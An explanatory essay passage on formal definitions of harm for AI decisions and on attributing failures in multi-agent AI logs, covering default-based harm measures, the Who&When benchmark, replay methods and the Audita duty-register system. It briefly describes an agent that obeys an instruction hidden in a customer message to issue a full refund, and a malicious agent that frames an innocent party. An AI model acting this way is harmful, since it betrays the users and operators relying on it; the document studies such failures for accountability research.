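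- H1: u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
- H2: X = x rather than x′ causes O = o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

X = x *strictly* harms the person if a third condition also holds:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have happened if X had been x′ and nothing else had been held fixed.

In the case where a second AI system stands by, let the patient's utility be 0 if he is injured and 1 if he is not, with d = 1. H1 holds because 0 < 1. H2 holds because the patient would have been fine if the first order had not been given and the second system had still been silent. H3 holds because without the first order the second system would have injured him anyway, and 0 ≤ 0. The first order therefore strictly harmed him, even though he would have been no better off without it. H2 fails for the operation because no available alternative was better, so the operation harmed nobody.

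The default matters most for omissions. In an example from the philosophical literature, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Let G be 1 if he gives them and O be 1 if Robin gets them, so O = G, and let Robin's utility equal O. Keeping the clubs is a but-for cause of Robin not getting them, so H2 holds. But Robin had no reason to expect clubs, so the default d is 0, and H1 fails because Robin's utility, which is also 0, is not less than d. Now suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. Then d = 1 seems reasonable, and with that default H1 holds and Batman has harmed Robin.

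Replacing the clubs with a waiter's tip doesn't change the equation or the utilities. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default is a tip, so a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, leaving nothing doesn't harm the waiter. Only d differs between the two cases. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing d and expect reasonable people to disagree, for instance about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life.

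### The car that didn't alert its driver

Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to an autonomous car carrying a driver called Bob. The car detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It could alert Bob, but its design standard allows a driver 10 seconds to react, and the collision is 8 seconds away. It drives into the safety fence instead, and Bob is hurt. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the other car, which would hurt him much more.

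Suppose first that the manufacturer gave the car only two options in such cases, to do nothing (F = 0) or to drive into the fence (F = 1). C is 1 if there is a stationary car ahead, FH is 1 if Bob's car hits the fence and CH is 1 if it hits the other car:

F = C

FH = F

CH = C × (1 − FH)

The outcome O is 0.5 if FH = 1, 0 if CH = 1, and 1 if both are 0. In the actual case, C = 1, so F = 1, FH = 1, CH = 0 and O = 0.5. The default is that Bob isn't injured, so d = 1.

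H1 holds, since 0.5 < 1. H2 holds because, with CH held at its actual value of 0 and F set to 0, the car hits nothing and O = 1, which is better than 0.5. The car therefore harmed Bob. With F set to 0 and nothing held fixed, CH = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 and O = 0. Since 0.5 is not less than or equal to 0, H3 fails and the harm isn't strict. The manufacturer can accept that its car harmed Bob but argue that the harm was justified because the only alternative was worse.

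Bob disagrees. He says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again without a scratch. His model has a third option, F = 2, for alerting him:

| Car's action | Outcome, nothing held fixed | Outcome, CH held at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (F = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Hit the fence (F = 1), what happened | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alert Bob (F = 2), if he is right | 1 | 1 |
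| Alert Bob (F = 2), if he is wrong | 0 | 1 |

If Bob is right about his driving, the comparison with F = 2 satisfies all three conditions, because 0.5 ≤ 1, so the car strictly harmed him. If he is wrong, an alert would have led to the collision, and the harm still isn't strict. The crash is the same in either case, so whether the harm is strict depends on what would have happened if the car had alerted Bob.

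Part of this dispute is factual, since tests on a track could measure how fast Bob reacts. The other part is about which values F may take, which favors the manufacturer because it decided what the car could do. If the car can't alert its driver, its failure to do so can't strictly harm him. One remedy is to give the manufacturer's decision its own variable, as with the hospital that connected an unreliable system to its pumps. Let S be 1 if the manufacturer lets the car alert drivers at short notice, and 0 otherwise. If Bob is right, S = 1 would have left him unhurt, so the manufacturer's actual decision, S = 0, strictly harmed him, whatever options the finished car had.

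The manufacturer might also argue for a lower default. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and breaks her arm. If Veronica could have rescued her without breaking it, and the default is a rescue with both arms intact, Veronica harmed Betty. But they find it defensible to set the default at the utility of drowning, because Betty presumably cared only about getting out alive. On that default, Veronica didn't harm her. With d = 0, the car didn't harm Bob either. This seems less persuasive for the car, because Veronica came across an emergency, whereas the manufacturer knew that its cars would meet stationary traffic and chose their response in advance.

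### The missed tumour

The brain scan case, in which an AI system overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies, has a simpler structure. Let T be 1 if the system flags the tumour and L be 1 if the patient lives. Assume that surgery would have saved him, so L = T, and let his utility equal L. The system's omission, T = 0, is a but-for cause of the death, and the alternative is better, so H2 and H3 both hold. The hospital and the family can agree on all this and still disagree about H1.

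The family's default is that a patient with an operable tumour survives, so d = 1 and the omission strictly harmed him. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under it. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, but only a very low default would help the hospital. Suppose it proposes the average result under its policy, and 95% of such patients survive. Then d = 0.95, the dead patient's utility of 0 is still below it, and H1 holds. To avoid having caused harm, the hospital would have to set d at 0, arguing that this system was always going to miss this particular tumour. Few families would accept that as the standard of care. The hospital would do better to admit the harm and defend the policy, as the car's manufacturer can.

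### Default actions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, attach the default to what the agent does. They choose a default action ā and compare the person's utility with what it would have been if the agent had done ā. When there is no uncertainty, the harm is

h = max(0, U(ā) − U(a))

where a is the actual action. When it is uncertain what ā would have led to, they average over the possibilities, given what did happen.

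On this approach, someone who keeps her own golf clubs causes no harm, because keeping them is the default action and so the actual and default utilities are equal. A shop assistant who keeps clubs that a customer has already paid for does cause harm, because the default is to hand them over. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't treat a dying patient harms him if the doctor's guidelines required treatment, whereas a bystander who doesn't treat him fails to benefit him.

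A default action suits omissions better than a default utility in one respect, because it can differ between agents. In the dosing case, the default utility d is set for the patient, so it is the same for everyone who might have helped him. If his injury puts him below d, the monitor and the pharmacist on another ward both count as harming him by not blocking the order, because both omissions are but-for causes. But the monitor's default action is to block an overdose and the pharmacist's is to get on with her work, so if harm is judged by default actions, only the monitor's omission counts as harm.

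Richens and colleagues press this point with a variation on the golf clubs example. Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Alice, who knows nothing about this, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. Eve clearly harmed Bob, so the default utility d has to be above his utility after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming him, because he would have been better off with her clubs. The default utility alone can't distinguish Alice from Eve, but Beckers and colleagues say that most of their account works with other definitions of actual causation. A modeller could use one with a normality ordering, so that Alice's omission and the pharmacist's no longer count as causes.

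### Can the default action do harm?

Beckers and colleagues object that, on this definition, an agent who performs the default action can never do harm, because the actual action and the default are the same. In their example, a doctor prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor did the right thing and still harmed the patient, but h = 0 if following clinical guidelines is the default.

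Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a baseline for comparison, so taking it isn't necessarily harmless. Any action is harmless compared with itself, just as any drug has zero effect compared with itself. For the allergic patient, they would compare the drug with no treatment, which gives a positive harm. They think the question "was this harmful?" is ambiguous until someone specifies the comparison.

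The reply deals with the allergic reaction, but the result depends heavily on which default action the modeller chooses. In the car example, h is 0 if the default is to do nothing and 0.5 if the default is to alert Bob and he is right. The tumour case also has two answers, depending on whether the default is to use the AI system or a human reader. Both approaches therefore leave the central choice to the modeller, but choosing a default action at least requires the modeller to state what the agent should have done instead, which is usually what the parties dispute.

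The two approaches also disagree about a numerical example from Richens and colleagues. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but doctors prefer Treatment 1. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, recalculate the harms with their own definition, taking a cure as the default. The last figure in the table follows from the same assumptions:

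| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Harmed, if the default action is no treatment | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmed, if the default utility is that of a cure | 16% | 20% | 46% |

The 10% are patients whom Treatment 2 kills but who would have recovered untreated. The 16% are patients who die after Treatment 1 but whom Treatment 2 would have cured (0.2 × 0.8). Without treatment, 50% die, and at least one of the treatments would have cured 92% of them, or 46% of all patients.

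Richens and colleagues maximise expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ measures how much the agent dislikes causing harm. Beckers and colleagues object that, with no treatment as the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Under the Richens objective, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treating nobody beats Treatment 2 only when λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues try λ = 10 and λ = 100 when choosing doses of the drug aripiprazole, so a λ above 3 isn't extreme.

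The 16% is also hard to accept, because those patients would all have died untreated and Treatment 1 only failed to save them. Richens and colleagues say that people would normally call the treatment less effective for these patients, not harmful to them. Using a cure as the default again counts failing to benefit someone as harming them.

### Holding variables fixed

Another objection concerns actual causation itself. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and his officer, who has a duty to help, doesn't try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried. A second shoots him because the officer didn't try. The soldier would have died either way, so Richens and colleagues think the officer failed to benefit him but didn't harm him. Yet if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter doesn't shoot and have the officer attempt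 the rescue, the soldier lives. H1 and H2 hold, and so does H3, because the soldier's utility is 0 either way.

This case is difficult for Beckers and colleagues because it has the same structure as the standby system case. The missing rescue corresponds to the first order, and the sharpshooter who never fired corresponds to the standby system, which never sent an order. Holding the backup fixed gives the right answer about the order, but it also implies that the officer caused harm.

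Richens and colleagues can separate the two cases by measuring harm along some causal paths and ignoring others. When a thief robs a victim just before another thief would have, they ignore the first thief's effect on the second and find direct harm. In the officer's case, they count every effect and find no harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller can tailor the result by choosing the paths, and they want a principled way to choose. The objection is fair, but their own definition cannot separate the cases unless one adds normality or something similar.

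### How much harm

*Quantifying Harm*, whose expanded version dates from 2026, turns the verdict into an amount. For a given alternative outcome o′, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and the total is the largest value over all the alternatives that satisfy the definition of causation. Suppose that a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so d = 0.2. If the customer, Alice, has only $5 in cash and gives all of it, there is no harm, because she had nothing better to offer. If she gives $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although $30 would be best for the waiter.

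For Bob's crash, the amount is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5 whether or not the car could have alerted him, because the paper leaves out H3 for simplicity. If we require H3, the amount is 0 when the car has two options and, provided Bob is right, 0.5 when it has three.

The paper also distinguishes failing to benefit someone from harming them, by replacing the single cutoff d with an interval. Outcomes below the interval are harms, outcomes above it are benefits, and outcomes inside it are neither. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring gifts costing $15 to $20, a $17 gift neither harms nor benefits the child.

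When the outcome is uncertain, the default utility d can change which action does least harm. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at utility 0.5, and surgery either cures him (utility 1) or, with probability 0.1, kills him (utility 0). If d = 1, the expected harm is 0.5 for the drug and 0.1 for surgery. If d = 0.5 because he has got used to living on the drug, the drug does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.05. An AI system that minimised expected harm would recommend surgery in the first case and the drug in the second, even though the medical facts are the same.

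The paper also lets people's attitudes to small risks affect the total. In its example, a driverless car has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that at 80% of the limit. Most buyers prefer the faster car, and the paper reproduces this preference by giving the tiny probabilities zero weight. This describes buyers well enough, but over a billion trips about 500 more people would die at the faster speed. The paper says that policymakers have to weigh how people treat small risks against how they should treat them.

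### Using the definitions in AI systems

Richens and colleagues wanted a definition of harm that an AI system could use when choosing actions. In their aripiprazole model, a slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the benefit by only 2%. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. Treatments 1 and 2 show why, since they have identical recovery rates and we need a causal model to tell that one of them kills people.

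*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks what an observer can infer about the harm an AI agent expects to do. It assumes that the agent's model of the world correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the agent is observed. The "counterfactual harm gap" is the harm the agent expects, according to its own model, from a decision compared with a baseline. If patients recover with probability p under the decision and q under the baseline, the gap must lie between max(0, q − p) and min(q, 1 − p). (The formula printed in the paper differs and seems to contain a slip, since it would put the harm of Treatment 1 at 0.3 or more.) For both treatments p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, so the gap is between 0 and 0.2. An observer who knew only the recovery rates couldn't tell whether the agent expected to harm nobody or one patient in five.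 The paper adds that, for some other definitions of harm, behaviour limits the agent's possible beliefs in a similar way.

Some recent work compares actions in pairs instead of against a fixed default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action with an alternative that does worse on average, and defines the action's harm rate as the proportion of people who would do worse under it than under the alternative. An action with a low average risk can still have a high harm rate if people's responses vary a lot.

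Pairwise comparisons can go in a circle, however. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, and yet C is more harmful than A. To see one way this can happen, take an invented case with three equally common types of patient. The first type does best on C, then B, then A; the second does best on B, then A, then C; and the third does best on A, then C, then B. Two thirds of patients do worse on A than on B, two thirds do worse on B than on C, and two thirds do worse on C than on A. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which can't produce a circle. Measuring every treatment against the same default action also avoids the circle, because each treatment then has a single number for its expected harm.

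So it matters who picks the default, and when. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing the side effects of AI agents' actions against a "safe default" that a contract fixes in advance. The safe default is the available action that serves the same intent while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. The operator can't wait to see the charge and then pick whichever default makes its action look least harmful. A rule like this would have stopped the car's manufacturer and Bob from choosing their baselines after the crash. But Bob would probably have had no say in the contract, and a manufacturer that wrote it alone could make "do nothing" the default.

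## Computing causes from the records of AI agents

An engineer who investigates a failure by a group of AI agents has a log of what each agent wrote or did at each step, but she rarely has equations to start from. The log can run to more than a hundred entries. Researchers call the task of finding the agent and the step that caused the failure "automated failure attribution". Most of their test cases are wrong answers to research questions, not injuries. But the engineer has the same difficulty as the hospital, because several agents contributed to the failure, some by not catching a mistake.

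### The earliest decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set the target that most later work uses, which is the earliest "decisive error" in a failed run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. An agent's mistake at step t of a failed run τ is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action gives a run τ′ with Z(τ′) = 0. The steps before t stay as they were, and the later steps change to fit the correction. A run may contain several decisive errors.

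This is roughly the but-for test plus a rule for picking one cause. In the dosing case, the AI system orders the overdose at step 1 and the monitor lets it through at step 2. Correcting either step would have prevented the harm, so both are decisive errors, and the rule picks the AI system's order because it came first. A monitor can only fail to stop something that has already begun, so the rule tends to pick harmful acts over failures to stop them. In the case of the false NHS record, the rule would pick the AI tool's draft, whereas the NHS representative blamed the human who saved it.

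What happens to the later steps also matters. Suppose a nurse rather than an agent enters the overdose order. At step 1, the monitor marks the order as safe and sends no alert. At step 2, a dispatch program, which should hold any order that has an alert, forwards this one without checking for alerts. This is the same as the earlier case of the unsent alert, except that the dispatch program replaces the inattentive operator.

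Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected one are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means correcting the monitor also corrects the dispatch program, so the patient is fine and the monitor's silence is the decisive error. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) instead let the run continue from the correction. The dispatch program then ignores the alert, and neither omission is decisive.

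*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback for failures that no single correction would reverse. It selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most. Here the two omissions tie, because correcting either one alone has no effect. But to estimate a step's effect, the paper's software corrects every step up to and including it and leaves later steps unchanged. The injury disappears only when the corrections reach step 2, so the software selects the dispatch program. Three nearly identical definitions can therefore attribute the injury to the monitor, to nobody and to the dispatch program, respectively.

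### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of these runs, 126 come from automatically generated teams of agents and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion. Since they worked from the logs and didn't re-run the systems, the labels record what the experts thought would have happened.

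In the benchmark's first tests, language models had to find the labelled agent and step. A model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step worked best for finding the step, but its average accuracy was 14.2%, only slightly better than random guessing, which finds the right step 11.6% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of system.

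Finding the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the step, partly because each agent usually acts several times. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a prediction can be wrong about the step and still be right about the agent.

By late 2026 the results were much better. Liao and colleagues trace information backwards from the final wrong answer, pick up to four suspect steps, and ask a language model whether repairing each one would have rescued the run. These are the accuracies when the software isn't given the correct answer to the original question:

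| | Hand-built, agent | Hand-built, step | Generated, agent | Generated, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Best of the three 2025 methods | 53.4% | 8.8% | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Their step accuracies are the highest among the eleven methods they compare, but on the hand-built system, two of every three answers about the step are wrong.

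In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the exact step where the error occurred in 90.9% of the 6,257 text runs in Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, though this may not mean the problem is nearly solved. The benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives much better labels than expert opinion, because the inserted error is known to have made the difference between success and failure.

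But it may also make the errors easier to spot. RecordRoute learns from labelled examples which words and fragments of text tend to mark the faulty entry, and does no causal reasoning. On TraceElephant, a set of 218 failures that arose naturally, it found the right step only 27.1% of the time. The drop isn't entirely due to the kind of error, because RecordRoute also had far fewer examples to learn from. Even so, 27.1% is probably the better guide to how such software would do on a real accident.

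### Failures that have no decisive step

All these targets assume that the failure happened at some step in the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested this assumption on agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They call a failure a harmful action if some step made the customer's goal unreachable, and an omission if the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable.

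To tell these apart, they took the correct sequence of database changes for each task and checked whether it would still work after each change the agent had made. The decisive step was the first change after which the sequence no longer worked. They found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In nearly all the others, the agent had given up too early.

For an omission, Naagarajan and Streif say, "there is no such step". Bernstein's technician and his safety check raise the same difficulty. An agent that stops too early could have carried on at any later moment, so its omission has no particular place in the log. By convention, the label therefore goes to the point where the agent stopped, which is when it handed the customer to a human or last used a tool.

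This convention makes high scores easy to get. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always picks the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, it did little better than chance. They therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the log. The methods they tested did not beat that rule on failures where the agent gave up, though several published systems clearly beat such rules on other data.

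### Replaying the run

Saying what would have happened on the basis of a log alone is largely guesswork. Replay methods run the agents again with one thing changed. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a causal model whose variables are the agent's actions and the results its tools return. The method works as follows:

1. Record what the agent had in front of it at each step (its instructions, its tools and the messages so far), along with what it did and what the tool returned.
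2. Write a function that scores how bad the outcome of a run is.
3. Choose a step, keep everything before it as recorded, and have the same model choose its action again.
4. Let the run continue to the end, repeat this many times, and count how often the outcome is bad.
5. Compare that frequency with what happened in the original run, and report a confidence interval for the difference.

The repetition is necessary because language models' actions are partly random. Besides redrawing an action, a user can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history, or swap the model from some step onwards.

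In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Redrawing the confirmation makes no difference, because the refund has already been issued. Redrawing the look-up seems to matter, because every later step is redrawn too, including the decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing makes a statistically significant difference, and calls it the point of commitment. Here, it is the decision to refund.

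Who&When picks the earliest decisive step, so its rule can disagree with Shah's. Suppose the AI system orders the overdose one time in ten when re-run, and the monitor misses half of all overdoses. Redrawing the order, and then the monitor's response, cuts the chance of injury from 1 to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Redrawing only the monitor's response cuts it to 0.5. Both steps matter, so Who&When's rule picks the order and Shah's picks the monitor's failure to block it.

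Suppose the monitor's threshold is so high that it misses this overdose every time. Redrawing its response leaves the chance of injury at 1, so the point of commitment moves back to the order. A monitor that catches the overdose half the time would therefore be blamed, but one that never catches it would not. This is because redrawing compares the monitor with its own usual behaviour, much as a default based on frequency does. An investigator could avoid this problem by forcing the monitor to block the order, but that would rely on a view about what the monitor should have done.

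When two steps cause a failure together, changing one step at a time can also produce reductions in the chance of failure that add up to more than 1. Suppose a failure occurs only if both steps go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.09. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.3. The two reductions, 0.91 and 0.7, add up to 1.61.

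Shah's alternative is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It averages how much each step adds to the chance of failure over every order in which one could fix the steps at their recorded actions. With neither step fixed, the chance of failure is 0.09, with one fixed it is 0.3, and with both fixed it is 1. Each step therefore gets

½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

The two Shapley values add up to 0.91, the difference between fixing both steps and fixing neither. Shapley values divide a fixed amount, unlike degrees of responsibility. In Shah's test on an artificial model with this total, the software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step.

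Replay also has practical limits. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools because, with real ones, every replay could issue another refund. Commercial models can also respond differently to the same input, even with their randomness set to zero.

None of these methods deals fully with a step that nobody took:

| Method | What it can pick | Can it pick a step never taken? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | an agent and a step at which it acted | no |
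| Wang and colleagues | a recorded message | no |
| Duan and colleagues | a recorded entry | no |
| Liao and colleagues | an agent and a recorded step | no, but it checks for omitted actions and can assign one to a nearby step |
| Shah | a recorded step | no, but a user could add a missing message to the history and see whether it would have helped |

If the monitor writes "no alert needed" in the log, any of these methods could pick that entry, but they have no entry to pick if the monitor writes nothing or nobody switched it on.

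### Omissions as unmet duties

Du and Chen's software, Audita, handles missing steps by comparing the log with a list of duties. They designed it for factories and warehouses where language models command robots. Every command is a signed message that cites the earlier messages it acts on and states its intended effect. Audita stores these messages in the log, which nobody can alter unnoticed. The operator keeps the list of duties, such as a supervisor program's duty to halt the robots when a person walks in.

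After an accident, someone defines the harm as a condition on the recorded state of the world, such as a person and a robot being less than half a metre apart. Audita then builds a causal model of the incident. For each message that leads to the harm through a chain of citations, the model has a variable for whether it was sent. The model also has a variable for each duty in force at the time whose required message never came. Du and Chen call variables of the second kind absence variables.

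In their basic omission case, a sensor records a person entering the area. The supervisor has a duty to send a halt within a set time and sends nothing, while a robot carries out an earlier command to move. If C is 1 when the move command stands and S is 1 when the supervisor fails to send the halt, the equation for the harm is

Y = C × S

This is the dosing equation with the monitor's silence coded as 1.

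Audita then goes through three stages. The first is a "production gate", which removes any message whose intended effect didn't happen or didn't contribute to the harm. If a halt had stopped one robot and a different robot had then hit the person, the gate would remove the command to the first robot. The second stage grades what is left, using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. A cause made up of |X| variables, tested with |W| others held at their actual values, gets the grade

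1 / (|X| + |W|)

and each agent receives the highest grade of any cause it belongs to. In Du and Chen's test scenarios no variables need to be held fixed, so two omissions that are jointly a cause get 1/2 each, the same as their degree of responsibility.

In the third stage, replay, Audita re-runs the incident with the proposed cause changed and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount. It tests a command by removing the message, but to test an omission it has to add a message that nobody wrote, and the result may depend on exactly when that message arrives. The log alone doesn't provide this time, so Audita runs the supervisor's approved policy on the recorded sensor readings and inserts the halt when the policy would have sent it.

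Du and Chen take the four parts of the verdict from negligence law: which duties each party had, which duties it breached, whether the breach changed the outcome, and how severe the harm was. In the omission case, the move command and the missing halt are both but-for causes with grade 1, but only the supervisor breached a duty. In the verdict, the sender of the command is involved but not culpable.

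Separating involvement from culpability also protects innocent parties from being framed. A malicious agent could send a dangerous command only when a colleague's routine message arrives, and cite that message as its reason. The message is then a but-for cause of the harm. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents in which an attacker framed an innocent party, using this trick or a subtler one. In every incident the framed party's degree of responsibility rose to 1, but Audita never classified that party as culpable, because the party had breached no duty.

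### How an absence gets past the gate

The production gate seems to rule out all omissions. In Du and Chen's main description, a set of candidates goes forward only if each member's intended effect was realised and led to the harm. A halt that nobody sent had no intended effect, so it cannot meet this condition.

Their supplementary notes resolve the problem by applying the gate only to messages. An absence variable enters the model directly from the duty register, without passing the gate, and the grading and replay stages then treat it like any other variable. An act or omission counts as a cause only if the harm depends on it. An act must also have helped to produce the harm, and for an omission, someone must also have had a registered duty to act.

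This combines Hall's idea of production, which Audita requires of acts, with McGrath's view that only omissions of what someone was supposed to do are causes. It also gives a simple answer to the problem of too many omissions. The pharmacist on another ward had no registered duty to block the order, so Audita's model has no variable for her failure to do so and cannot be used to test whether an alert pharmacist would have saved the patient. Halpern and Hitchcock would include her omission in the model and rank its witness as too abnormal for the omission to count as a cause.

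### Tests on simulated accidents

Du and Chen tested Audita on CulpaBench, their own set of over 1,000 simulated robot incidents. They based its scenarios on 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from US safety agencies. In 11 of the records, someone had left out a required safeguard, such as locking off the power. In another 7, a machine started unexpectedly during maintenance.

A separate program, which shared no code with Audita, computed the correct answers by re-running each simulated incident without particular commands or with the missing halt added. Comparing the two programs revealed a fault in the gate. It had been discarding all halt commands, so it missed incidents where a badly timed halt caused the harm.

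The table gives each method's error on the omission scenario, averaged over 300 randomly varied incidents. The error measures how far the reported degrees of responsibility are from the true ones, so 0 is perfect:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Audita | 0.000 |
| Audita without the duty register | 0.500 |
| Language model reading the log (all three Who&When formats) | 0.500 |
| Changing one recorded step at a time, as in Shah | 0.500 |
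| Shapley values | 0.667 |
| Picking the most unusual message | 1.000 |

Without the duty register, Audita does no better than a language model reading the log, so its advantage on omissions can't come from the causal definition, the gate and the replay stage alone.

Du and Chen also froze the software and tested it on a new scenario, in which a robot hits a maintenance worker because nobody sent the halt required before he went in. Every command sent was proper. In all 74 incidents, Audita attributed the harm to the missing halt alone. The one-step method always blamed the innocent sender of the only command. Language models blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the prompt listed the duty-holder who had failed to send the halt as a candidate. Du and Chen stress that Audita needs no such hint, but its duty register already contains the same information.

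Another test used 300 simulated incidents with no culprit. Audita did not name a culprit in any of them, but the language models named one every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

A test with live language models suggests that failures to catch an error are common. Several solvers worked on school maths problems, and an aggregator had a duty to combine their answers in a set way. In 138 of the 145 bad outcomes, both a solver and the aggregator were causes, so naming only the solver would have left out a cause. Du and Chen also found that in 58.7% of the Who&When runs, an agent whose role was to verify or coordinate stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the agent the experts blamed. They inferred these duties from the agents' role names, so the figure is rough.

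### What Audita depends on

These results come from a preprint, and Du and Chen designed both the software and the benchmark. In CulpaBench's true answers, a party is culpable only if it helped to cause the harm and breached a registered duty, and Audita applies the same rule to the same register. An error of zero therefore shows that Audita computes its own definition correctly, but an accident investigator might still disagree with the verdict. Du and Chen haven't yet tried Audita on physical robots or on a system in commercial use.

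Audita also needs to re-run the incident exactly. This requires fixed copies of the models, fixed random seeds and one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. With commercial models that the operator can't keep fixed, replay gives only a statistical estimate. The Who&When logs can't be re-run at all. Audita's advantage disappears when it has only a log to work with, and a cut-down version found the right agent in 40.8% of these logs, compared with 41% to 51% for language models reading them.

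The record must also be complete. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, 0.157 of the responsibility could no longer be detected, though Audita never assigned it to anyone else. Computing time is a smaller problem, roughly doubling with each extra candidate cause, from about a second for 8 candidates to about a minute for 14.

The hardest requirement is that someone must write down the duties before the accident. Each duty has to be something a program can check from the agent's own messages and the information it had, such as "send a halt within two seconds of a person entering" rather than "take reasonable care." The choice of duties matters because when Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

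A gap in the register could affect a verdict, as the case of the unsent alert shows. Suppose the hospital registers only the monitor's duty to send an alert about any overdose and the operator's duty to act on any alert she receives. The monitor sends nothing, and the operator has muted her alerts. Her duty never comes into force because no alert arrives, so she gets no absence variable. When Audita inserts the missing alert and re-runs the night, she doesn't act on it and the patient is still injured. The monitor has breached its duty but isn't a cause, the operator has breached nothing, and the overdose order is the only cause left. If the hospital had also required the operator to confirm at the start of each shift that her alerts were on, her failure to confirm and the monitor's failure to send the alert would together be a cause of the injury, with a grade of 1/2 each.

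## How people assign causation to AI systems and humans

Audita's verdicts depend on a list of duties. Ordinary people's causal judgements seem to depend on duties too, even when an experimenter asks only about causation. The best-known evidence is a 2008 experiment by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk, which administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take one. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants rated how far they agreed that each person had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. A later replication found a weaker version of the same pattern.

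Both people took a pen, and on the natural reading of the story the receptionist would have had one if either had left theirs on the desk. The but-for test therefore treats them alike. They differ only in whether the rule allowed them to take pens, and Halpern and Hitchcock designed their normality ordering partly to capture results like this.

Norms affect judgements about omissions in a similar way. Henne describes an experiment he and two colleagues published in 2017, in which a character called Kate doesn't oil a machine and it breaks down. Some participants read that she was supposed to oil it, and others that she was supposed not to. Both groups read that Kate not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down, and later had to fill in the verb from memory. Those who had read that she was supposed to oil it were more likely to misremember the verb as "caused".

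### Alternatives or blame

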